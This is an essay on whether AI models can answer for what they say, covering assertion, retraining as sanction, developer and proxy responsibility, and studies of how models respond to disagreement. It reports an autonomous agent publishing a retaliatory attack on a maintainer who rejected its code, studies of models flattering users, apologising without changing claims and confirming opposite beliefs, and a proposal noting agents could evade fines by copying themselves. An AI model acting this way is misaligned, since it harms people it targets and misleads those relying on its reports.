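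Keshet thinks models lack both. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. He says the same of a model's sentences. Software picks the words partly at random, so a model asked twice whether there are true contradictions might lean towards yes the first time and no the second without having changed its mind. Keshet makes no exception for models that write out intermediate reasoning and compare several candidate answers, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score and do not recognise one reason as better than another.

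This last step depends on an old and unresolved dispute about whether processing symbols can amount to understanding them. Williams and Bayne describe evidence that complicates Keshet's picture. In two models from the LLaMA family, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. That looks somewhat like belief. Keshet could still answer that such a state has no meaning for the model itself, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show otherwise. His point about random selection is more secure. When a model gives two contradictory answers, the second does not by itself withdraw the first, so a critic can't tell from either one which view the model is supposed to be defending.

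Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, asks instead whether a model can give its word. He argues that in the best cases, people pass on knowledge by cooperating. The speaker considers what the listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. He thinks fairness requires the listener to return it, and he calls accepting the benefit without returning the respect "mooching".

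Almotahari's argument that models lack discursive respect rests on what people owe them. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are halfway through a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it something, so he concludes that it has none. Without that respect, he argues, a model can't cooperate in the required sense or give its word. He doesn't deny that people can learn from models, but they may do so as they learn from a reliable clock, or as monkeys learn from each other's calls.

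A reader can agree about the browser tab and still reject the conclusion. Closing the tab may be fine simply because it hurts nobody. Something that couldn't be hurt might still attend closely to what a listener wants to know, and it isn't obvious that the listener would owe it anything in return. Almotahari accepts that a model vulnerable to the right kind of harm could be a cooperative speaker. His argument and Butlin and Viebahn's therefore depend on much the same uncertain question, whether anything can go badly for a model.

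Readers take Priest's word on smaller matters, such as whether he has described a rival theory fairly or whether an article he cites contains the argument he attributes to it, though hardly any take his word that contradictions are true. If Almotahari is right, a model can also be a good source on these smaller matters, but it can't vouch for its claims about them.

### Whether retraining is a sanction

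Early in 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, said that AI tools could not be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, and *Nature* adopted a similar rule. Miller (2023), in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, disagrees, arguing that any model able to make a real scientific contribution can also be responsible for its errors.

A model's contribution would have to consist of language, so a model that makes one must be using language. Miller, following Wittgenstein, thinks that using language means following public rules, and that anyone who follows a rule can also get it systematically wrong. Models make such mistakes when they state falsehoods as fact, and these errors aren't bugs that a programmer wrote into the software.

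Miller argues that taking responsibility for an error can't mean facing punishment, because journals credit dead authors and institutions rarely punish living ones for misconduct. At most, journals can expect every author to be able, in principle, to learn from mistakes. Models have that ability, because developers can use the mistakes in further training. Miller left open whether any model could yet meet the condition of contributing to science, but it is much easier now to accept that one could.

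Dead authors are a weaker example than they seem, because most of them expected to face critics when they wrote, and their papers still carry a name that readers can connect with other work. Learning from mistakes makes an author more reliable, but reliability is different from accountability. A developer decides which of a model's errors to correct, and can retrain the model without letting anyone question it. Miller mentions that false statements have already damaged the reputation and earnings of AI systems, but those earnings belong to companies.

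Several writers deny that changing a model amounts to punishing it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that engineers can update a model, restrict it or shut it down, and that this can greatly improve its behaviour. But it argues that a human sanction changes the future of the person who acted, while an update changes an artefact that had no professional standing to lose. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this "sanction incapacity" and argues that better engineering can't remove it. Kun also treats updates and sanctions as separate stages in a chain of accountability, but he is less strict, allowing that an update might sometimes count as a sanction. He wants accountability to lead to updates because its purpose is to protect future users.

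Retraining does for readers part of what a philosopher's stake does. If raters mark a model down for misquoting its sources, it will probably misquote them less, even in conversations that nobody checks. But raters, like referees, can recognise a misquotation more easily than they can tell whether the liar sentence is both true and false.

But a philosopher's stake also affects whether she publishes, so readers can infer something about her confidence from the fact that she did. A chatbot asked for the best argument for dialetheism will normally produce one, however weak it is. The student therefore can't infer anything from the fact that the chatbot produced an argument, and no training penalty would change that unless it taught the model to refuse. It would be more useful to train the model to add an honest estimate of the argument's strength.

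Withdrawing a model works even less well as a sanction. Developers retire old versions when they have better or cheaper ones, regardless of how well the old ones argued, so the prospect of withdrawal gives a model no reason to argue carefully.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes giving AI systems something to lose. They could own property, pay for their computing, or hold bank accounts that stop working when the money runs out, and fines could then deter them as they deter companies. This might work even if the systems aren't conscious, because a system that plans ahead to protect its balance would avoid fines whether or not it minded paying them. *No One to Blame* may therefore be too quick to rule out an engineering solution. The proposal's main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that an agent could evade a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials,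 as owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. Someone would also have to decide when a philosophical argument was bad enough to deserve a fine.

### When the complaint goes to the developer

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that when a model can't be held responsible for what it writes, the developer is often the wrong one to hold responsible instead. The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described an office lift that learns from traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Matthias argued that the manufacturer could not justly be blamed, because it could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.

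Löhr thinks speech creates a responsibility gap of its own. Someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays owes it to the friend to be right, but not to a stranger who never heard the remark. Löhr imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that adapts to its owner over a year. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon must fix the mistake, because Alexa only passed on the order. But suppose Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning. The owner has been let down, but neither Amazon nor anyone else seems to owe an apology.

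Löhr concludes that people can either extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or decide that chatbots don't really speak, in which case there are no words for what they do.

The second option isn't as bleak as he makes it sound. Proto-assertion and reliable signalling are attempts to describe what chatbots do without crediting them with full speech, and Fintan Mallory suggests that users engage in a kind of make-believe. The first option has a practical problem. Löhr's imaginary Alexa apologises for its mistakes, but it loses nothing however often it apologises, so calling it responsible would leave the owner blaming something that cannot make amends.

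The oven example also depends on a product that keeps learning after the sale. A released chatbot version normally stays the same from one conversation to the next, and its developer could have tested it for longer, so "It is still learning" is a poor excuse. Löhr argues more convincingly that a company can be responsible for its product without being responsible for every sentence it produces. A company that develops a chatbot can reasonably say that it has no view on whether there are true contradictions and never told anyone that there are.

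*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that training combines many people's judgements in a single set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. In most institutions one person may catch another's mistake, but a bad guideline for the people who rate a model's answers affects every copy of the model at once, unless something later catches it. When the result is bad, people tend to blame the model, which protects those who made the decisions. A student who reads a model's unfair account of a theory of truth may be seeing the effect of a choice somebody made months earlier about what a good answer looks like.

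Some of these choices are public, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. Under the versions published in 2025, a model was to take an objective standpoint by default. On a subject with several sides, it was to describe the significant views, put each in its strongest form, and give more attention to those with more support. If a user asked for the case for a view anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, the model was to provide it without distorting facts.

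Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. It says that seeking the truth can take courage, including the courage to disagree with experts, and that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when official bodies take another view. Where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, it says Claude should be balanced. It also says Claude should be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so arguing a side at a user's request doesn't count as lying.

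When a student requests the best case for dialetheism, the developer's own rules don't treat the conclusion as something the model sincerely asserts. That makes sense, since a debating coach who argues both sides isn't lying either. But the student may not realise this, because the page can look exactly like one by an author who believes every word. The developer can fairly answer for its policy on how the model handles such requests. Critics can ask whether the model tells students that most philosophers with a view on the matter reject true contradictions, and whether it describes the orthodox replies as well as their supporters would.

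### A legal duty to tell the truth

Published rules are voluntary, and a company can change them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a legal duty for developers. They worry more about careless speech than about absurd errors. Careless speech is their term for confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or a bias towards one school of thought. Each such answer does little damage, but together they could gradually make people's knowledge worse and more uniform.

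Wachter and colleagues looked for an existing duty in European Union law and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions, sectors or state institutions. They found the most promising precedent in a German case, where the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Their proposal would require developers to align models with "ground truth", the accepted facts used to check an answer, and to draw on a wide and representative range of sources. The public would have a say in how developers did this, through open and democratic processes.

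Such a duty could deal with many errors in a page about dialetheism. If the page cites an article that doesn't exist, or attributes to Priest the view that every contradiction is true, anyone can find the mistake by checking the published record. But no one can use that record to settle whether the liar sentence is both true and false. A court might rely on the majority view of philosophers instead, but it would then be treating heterodoxy as a kind of error.

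Wachter and colleagues would probably object to that. They complain that models already tend to define truth by consensus, because a claim that appears often in the training text is more likely to appear in an answer. Their requirement to draw on a range of sources suits philosophy better than their requirement about ground truth, since it would give developers a reason to represent minority positions properly. A developer could then be at fault for a model that left dialetheism out of a survey of the liar paradox, but not for one that argued for it.

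### The person who speaks through the machine

Some philosophers look for a person behind the machine who counts as the speaker. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to the request a young girl makes when her father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it. This is a proxy speech act, or a proxy assertion when the words state something, and the person responsible for it is the principal.

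The idea works best when the principal is easy to identify. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that uses software to write traffic fines. The department has agreed in advance to stand behind whatever the software issues, so a driver with a complaint knows where to send it. Someone who has a model write a paper on true contradictions and submits it to a journal under her own name is in a similar position to the department. She presents the paper's claims as hers, whether or not she has read them carefully.

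Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. One only reads out a script. The other, like a press secretary answering questions, has some freedom in how she puts the principal's view, and makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks. If she gets it wrong, the principal can blame her. A model that writes a whole paper from a one-line request does far more than read a script, but treating it as a press secretary would require it to be capable of assertion and open to sanction, a requirement that the idea of a proxy was supposed to avoid.

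This may not matter much for the journal paper, since a person can adopt a text she didn't write, as politicians do with speeches, and take on responsibility for defending it. However, she may not be able to defend it. If a referee asks why the paper rejects a particular consistent theory, she can face the consequences by apologising or withdrawing the paper, but she can't explain reasoning she never did.

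The problem is even simpler for the student in a logic course. There is no principal, because nobody is using the machine to tell the student anything. Williams and Bayne make this objection to proxy accounts of ordinary chatbots. The developer hasn't endorsed the page, and the only other person involved is the student, who asked for it to learn something. The student can't be both the author who answers for the argument and the reader who is owed that answer.

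Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never made. Their conclusion is most plausible where readers have to take something on trust, such as a report of what an article contains. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a practical reason for wanting a person behind a claim. People who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it, so that others can learn how reliable they are. A student who pastes the chatbot's page into an online discussion and writes "I think this is right" takes on a small stake of that kind, but not if the student only writes "look what the AI came up with".

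### An agent without a known operator

An autonomous agent can publish without anyone making even that choice. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account named MJ Rathbun, citing the project's rule that contributions come from people. According to Willison (2026), the contribution proposed a minor speed improvement and was clearly the work of an AI. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping", and that he disputed some of its claims.

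Shambaugh investigated and reported in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the 1,100-word attack appeared eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It suggests that nobody was supervising each step, but it can't show whether somebody had told the agent to retaliate. That question matters a good deal for accountability, because a person who orders an attack is its author, while one who leaves software running unattended is at most negligent. Shambaugh thought the answer mattered less than people supposed, because both possibilities were alarming.

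At first nobody could find that person. In mid-February, the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several AI models. Anyone complaining to the model's developer would therefore first have had to work out which model wrote the post.

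The operator had now given an explanation, which is one part of accountability. But he was anonymous, so readers who found it inadequate couldn't connect it with anything else he had done, and his reputation was protected. No editor had checked the post and vouched for it either, as the editors of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* do for pseudonymous authors.

Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, whose article on the affair contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement. Readers knew whom to blame and what the site would have to do to regain their trust. The Shamblog also quotes a comment from the agent's account. An employer can warn or dismiss a subordinate, according to the comment, but "what can an operator actually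 do to an autonomous agent" beyond adding a note to its instructions? The operator could have stopped the posts by switching the agent off, whether or not that would have been a sanction.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the general problem that sanctions on humans act on their bodies, assets or feelings, which an AI agent doesn't have in the usual sense. Sanctions therefore fall on whoever is responsible for the agent, if anyone can find them. By then the agent may have acted many more times, and penalising its operator doesn't by itself change what the agent does next.

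An agent that posts arguments for dialetheism would do much less harm than one that attacks a named person, but its errors might last longer. Shambaugh knew within hours that the post was about him, and he had the time and technical knowledge to reply the same day. If an agent misdescribes a theory of truth on a dozen discussion sites, the few people who could correct it may never see the posts.

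## Can a model answer its critics and build a track record?

If one of those few people does see a post and objects, almost any current model can reply within seconds, politely and at length. But to answer a critic well, it also has to defend its position against bad objections and revise it in response to good ones. The revision has to last, or the next reader will meet the same mistake. Priest said in the 1990s what would change his mind, and critics can still check what he writes now against that. A model would need similar continuity to build a track record, a history of its earlier claims and how they fared that others can inspect.

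### How models respond to disagreement

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested what 14 models do when a user disagrees with them. They used 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After each model had answered, a scripted user raised one of six kinds of objection:

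- The claim is false.
- The claim has no evidence behind it.
- The model doesn't know enough, or reasons badly.
- The answer contradicts established knowledge.
- The model isn't qualified to give advice.
- The advice could do harm.

Each objection came in mild, medium and strong wording, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Some objections suit only some questions (a date can't be harmful advice, for example), which left 2,310 scenarios. Each of the 14 models answered every scenario, giving 32,340 replies. Llama 3.3 70B, also one of the 14, then classified each reply on four separate points.

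| Point | Most common result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the original claim | Kept, 65% | Softened 18%, dropped 15%, replaced 1.5% |
| Whose authority the reply relied on | The model's own, 75% | An outside expert or source, or the user |
| How the reply treated the user | Agreement, praise or apology, 85% | Open resistance 2%, otherwise neutral |
| What supported the reply | Reasoning, 56% | A named source 12%, otherwise vague appeals or nothing |

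A human expert who labelled 320 of the replies agreed with the sorting 82% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other slightly less often, and had the most trouble judging how much a model had revised its claim.

Models often seemed to concede while keeping their original claim. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the claim. When a user doubted its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model said the user was right, repeated the same date and apologised for the error. Apologies became almost twice as common as the wording of the challenge went from mild to strong, although the stronger wording added no reasons.

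GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5 7B is just as small and dropped its claim in under 2%. The kind of objection also mattered. When users called a factual claim false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it 23 percentage points more often than it usually kept claims, while DeepSeek 7B kept it 25 points less often. When users warned of harm, GPT-5.2 was much less likely to keep its advice unchanged. It presumably softened the advice, since it almost never dropped a claim.

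Models also referred people elsewhere, mainly when there was a recognised profession to refer them to. They did so in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but in about 14% about political or religious advice. Philosophy probably resembles politics and religion here, because no profession has the job of settling disputes about, for example, the liar sentence.

The scripted objections contained no arguments, and about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct. Models that kept their first answers to those questions were therefore usually right to do so. But a model that never changed its answers would also have done well, and the experiment can't show how any of the models would respond to a good objection.

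Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to an exchange in which ChatGPT agreed with a critic who called it "a bad Bayesian". The critic complained that it tends to agree with a counterargument instead of assessing whether the argument is better or worse than expected.

A Bayesian revises a belief according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were false than if it were true. Suppose an arguer is 80% confident in a thesis, or odds of 4 to 1. Every interesting thesis attracts objections, so an objection of a given quality may be just as likely whether the thesis is true or false, in which case the odds should stay at 4 to 1. If the objection is four times as likely when the thesis is false, the odds should fall to even. An arguer who concedes to every objection treats them all as unexpectedly good, so the critic learns nothing from its concessions.

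Models also make partial concessions. In one comparison in *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), three open models conceded at least partly in 33% to 50% of cases, relative to their baseline answers, but fully in only 2% to 11%. Whether they conceded often depended on the phrasing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how eight models judged the persuasiveness of arguments in the first person and as observers. GLM-4.7 gave the same verdict both ways in 90% of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 41%. Gemini was receptive to arguments in the first person but resisted them as an observer, so a critic who persuaded it in conversation would have learned little about how it would rate the same argument elsewhere.

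### Whether a model has a position to change

A position is hard to criticize if it changes with the wording of the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of test questions when the questions were reworded. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) examined political stances, which are closer to philosophy because they have no answer key. It compared multiple-choice questions with two freer ways of asking for a stance, using politicians' social media posts and a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B. The multiple-choice stance matched the others in only 55% to 60% of the cases compared.

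These figures may exaggerate the problem, because sensible people can also give two answers to an ambiguous question or pick at random between options they don't care about. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to rule out both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked every model each one 20 times. A judge model then grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Graham and colleagues used the group sizes to calculate an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all twenty answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

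OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged about 1.06. One stray answer out of 20 would give 1.22, so on most questions all 20 answers agreed. Graham and colleagues don't conclude that these models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The test also leaves out most of what philosophers argue about, such as the truth value of the liar sentence, which few people would call a high-stakes question and which has no obviously desirable answer.

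*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' stated preferences depend on how a question is framed, but notes that people's answers do too. It suggests testing people and models on the same items to see whose answers shift more.

By default, models seem to lean towards certain philosophical views. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University in London, gave several models the questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another even where philosophers are divided. For instance, they were more inclined than philosophers to favour vegetarianism or veganism. If several models endorse a minority view, they shouldn't count as several independent dissenters.

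Freeborn is careful about calling these answers beliefs, because models often play a role suggested by the prompt and may change their answers under pressure. An earlier experiment, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, made the role-playing explicit by asking five older models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them".

### What a chatbot's apology lacks

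When people apologise for a mistake, others usually learn from the apology what to expect from them in future. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that this isn't true of a chatbot's apology. They take their standard from Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, such as accepting blame for one's own wrong and committing to not repeating it.

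Magnus and colleagues take one of their examples from Microsoft's Copilot. A user began a conversation by writing that an answer Copilot had given some days earlier was wrong and had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry", asked what the topic had been and offered to get it right this time. It accepted the complaint even though it couldn't know whether the earlier conversation had happened. Magnus and colleagues observe that someone who apologised to everyone with a grievance, justified or not, might be keeping the peace but wouldn't be sincere.

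Magnus and colleagues argue that even when a chatbot does better after an apology, the improvement doesn't come from a decision that the apology expressed. Part of their case rests on the claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which other philosophers dispute. The point about reform doesn't depend on that claim, because a model could have beliefs and still be unable to make a decision that holds in its future conversations.

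They also explain why it is more useful to treat a chatbot's statements as assertions than to treat its apologies as sincere. A reader can look up a claim such as "Priest wrote this in 1987", but treating "I'm sorry" as sincere only involves imagining something about the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues do allow that apologies could become informative if chatbots apologised more for worse errors and refused to apologise when they had made none.

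Alnasser and colleagues' results suggest that a few models can partly answer their critics. When Claude Haiku 4.5 apologised, it usually also conceded something. But when Grok 4.1 apologised, it kept its claim more than 85% of the time, so its apologies were a poor guide to whether it had changed its position.

### What breaks a record

Most of what a critic achieves in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, a set of trained weights, from an instance, a single run of that model. An instance can form a belief that other instances don't share, either because someone has shown it new evidence or because its reasoning happened to take a different course.

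Instructions can also change a model's views. Many chatbots begin with a system prompt, which is text that the company running the service places before the user's first message. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models 42 questions about topics such as human nature, truth and what reality consists of. The prompt "You are a philosopher." changed relatively few answers, though it moved the models towards the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions they measured, and the models became more inclined to accept determinism and to think that truth is relative. Users who can't see the system prompt can't tell whether they are arguing with the model's usual view or one produced by somebody's instructions.

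New versions also interrupt a model's track record, and even current models from the same company can differ. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that gave up their claims most readily, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 held to its factual claims more firmly when users contradicted them. Outsiders can also retrain a model on their own material. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times and got compatible answers every time. A copy that other researchers had retrained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of itself. The retrained copies were much less consistent in general, although mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two of them.

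Suppose Ana tells a model that she believes some contradictions are true, and asks whether she is right. Ben tells the same model that he believes no contradiction could be true, and asks the same question. The model writes each of them a page supporting their view. Ana points out that her page misdescribes one of the consistent theories of truth, and the model thanks her and corrects it.

Both would quite likely get support. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested six models with prompts in which a user stated a belief or its opposite. On philosophical topics, when the comparisons involved supporting arguments, models confirmed about 75% of both positive and negative beliefs. If the two sets of beliefs were exact opposites, models must have confirmed both sides at least about half the time. In comparisons without supporting arguments, they confirmed 83% of negative statements beginning "I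 think" and only 19% of positive ones. They apparently leaned toward the negative side on these questions, but not when supporting arguments were involved.

The model's record on true contradictions then depends on how someone counts its answers. If they count every answer, the record contains one defence of dialetheism and one of the orthodox view, so the model was right once and wrong once whichever side is correct. Over millions of conversations, such a record would mostly reflect what users wanted to hear.

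Someone could instead count only answers to a neutral question in a new conversation. If 80 out of 100 such answers rejected true contradictions, 15 left the matter open and 5 accepted them, the tally would be useful information about one version of the model. Freeborn's survey provides roughly this kind of information. But such a tally is closer to an opinion poll than to a philosopher's record, because it leaves out Ana's correction. The developer could use her correction in training, but that would produce a new version. And if Ana had received a reply stating what would change the model's position, Ben wouldn't know about it, and the instance he uses wouldn't be bound by it.

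It seems more promising to judge the model as people judge a barrister, whose record does not consist of personal convictions. Readers could check how often a given version describes opposing theories accurately, whichever side it has been asked to take. The mistake on Ana's page would count against it, and a fair account of dialetheism on Ben's page would count in its favour. This record would not be evidence about whether there are true contradictions, but it would help readers decide how far to rely on the model's description of the debate.

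### Where outcomes arrive

Some AI systems already have good track records in fields where events show who was right. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and bots estimate the probabilities of future events. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier.

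These records belong to bots, which combine a model with instructions and other software. An operator can replace the model inside a bot and keep the same account. The record then partly reflects the operator's choices, but readers can still treat the bot as one continuing forecaster and compare its past answers with what happened.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) are more sceptical. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that human judgement, for all its biases, develops under constant correction from the world, other people and institutions, while language models only continue patterns in text. The forecasting results make it hard to believe that continuing patterns prevents a system from judging well. Their point about correction is stronger, because events publicly correct forecasts on Metaculus but nothing comparable happens in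 an ordinary conversation about the liar paradox.

Developers can also build some correction into training. If a model loses points for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know", it scores best by answering only when it is sufficiently likely to be right. The philosopher deciding whether to publish faces a similar choice. Without that penalty, guessing never lowers the model's score.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both ranked near the top of the firm's general index, so the difference in their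 rates is unlikely to come from ability. Their developers most likely trained them to treat guessing differently, but the rates alone can't prove this, and the models ran at different effort settings.

A low guessing rate would help a student reading about dialetheism. If the student asks whether Priest discussed a particular objection, "I don't know" is a more useful answer than an invented page reference. But a developer can penalise wrong answers only on questions that someone can already answer correctly.

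### What could stand in for outcomes in philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, says the biggest difficulty for AI philosophy is that nobody can generally verify the answers. There is no date on which a proposed solution to the liar paradox turns out right or wrong, as there is for an election forecast. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says there is no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, though he expects that to change.

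One substitute is to have experts grade the arguments. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues of how 16 philosophy scholars judged AI. The scholars resisted AI at first, then accepted it as a tool. Later they recognised its competence but argued that real philosophy requires understanding, a body and responsibility for what one says. In interviews they consistently denied that AI could be a philosopher, but when they rated anonymous texts, they credited AI with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

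Weinberg suspects a mixture of unfairly changed standards and honest rethinking. The two judgements needn't conflict, since an original argument can come from something that takes no responsibility for it. With only 16 participants, the study can't show how common this pattern is in the profession, but it does suggest that graders shouldn't know who or what wrote a text.

Experts may also find it harder than they expect to tell a philosopher's work from an imitation. Schwitzgebel (2023) and his collaborators trained GPT-3, an early model, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett picked out his answers more often than chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected. Sounding like Dennett is some evidence of competence, but not evidence that the answer is correct or even that Dennett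 would have stood by it.

A larger test of expert grading, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, is under way. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited essays written mainly by AI and offered $11,000 in prizes. Entrants could submit up to three essays and had to explain how they had produced each one. David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers are judging the essays, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) praises the judges but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where models may do better.

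The winning essays could show how good AI philosophy can be when people guide it and choose what to submit, but they won't show how good a typical answer is. An entrant might generate a hundred essays and submit the best, while a student who asks a chatbot about dialetheism gets whatever it produces first.

Expert grading is also slow, so researchers have tried using models as graders. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested how well models judge philosophical arguments. Newer and more capable models from the same company generally did better, even though training to please users might have made them worse, as might safety training if it discouraged them from questioning accepted ideas. This improvement makes large-scale grading more practical, but a model that learns to match human ratings will also learn any prejudice in them. A rater who finds the idea of true contradictions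 absurd may mark down a good argument for it, and a model trained on that rater's marks would probably do the same.

A second substitute is to see whether an argument survives criticism, as Priest's has for forty years. An argument a chatbot makes in a private conversation can't be tested this way, since no critic sees it. And because a model can keep replying indefinitely, having the last word proves little, so somebody has to judge the replies.

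*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a way to test how well a model answers criticism. The model responds to a dilemma, then answers critical questions about its reasoning. Two other models grade each answer by whether its claims are reasonable to believe, are relevant to the conclusion and give enough support for it. People review the cases where the graders disagree.

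Many models write out their reasoning before they answer but usually can't see that text afterwards, so the experimenters had to paste it back into the conversation before asking a model to defend it. A philosopher may misremember why she reached a conclusion, but she doesn't normally need a critic to supply her reasoning. Once a model has its reasoning back, graders can compare its defence with those of other models, but the defence doesn't change what the model will say to the next person.

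The last substitute is to score models on the parts of philosophy that people can check. Strohmaier thinks AI is most promising in areas that allow this, such as decision theory and formal epistemology, and suggests that models could formalise published theories and search for counterexamples. Much of the debate over dialetheism can be checked too. Logicians can determine whether a contradiction follows from a given theory of truth, or whether Priest's logic stops a contradiction from entailing every claim, and software can verify some of these proofs. Readers can also look up the citations.

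A good score on such questions is useful, but readers can easily expect too much from it. Suppose a model gets 95% of checkable claims right and writes a page containing ten of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even a page without errors does not settle the main disagreement, because there is no answer key for which theory of truth is more contrived.

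## If the argument is on the page, does it matter who stands behind it?

Who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is valid or whether its premises are true. The three lines that lead from "This sentence is false" to a contradiction are as good in a chatbot's reply as in Priest's book. Rejecting a claim because of the person who made it is the ad hominem fallacy. If readers have the whole argument in front of them, the author's reputation, job and willingness to answer critics look like distractions.

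Who stands behind an argument doesn't affect whether it is good. But readers have to decide whether to spend time on an argument, and how much of it to take on trust, before they know how good it is, and many never find out. Its source may help them decide.

### The paper Bob wrote in his sleep

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it, provided a human sponsors it. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a cover letter explaining what happened, and the referees and editors all vote to accept it before they read the letter. They expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish the paper. They would say the same if Bob had hit keys at random for half an hour, or if the paper had appeared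 when his laptop fell down the stairs. They argue that a journal's main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy, and Bob's paper is excellent however it came about.

Journals also help universities decide whom to hire. Bob might be a terrible philosopher when awake and still beat a better candidate, Maria, because of the papers he wrote in his sleep and published. Eva and colleagues reply that this is the hiring committee's problem. Editors wouldn't let the fact that publication would transform an undergraduate's career count for or against her brilliant term paper. Nor would they cancel an accepted paper because its author had died and could no longer answer for it.

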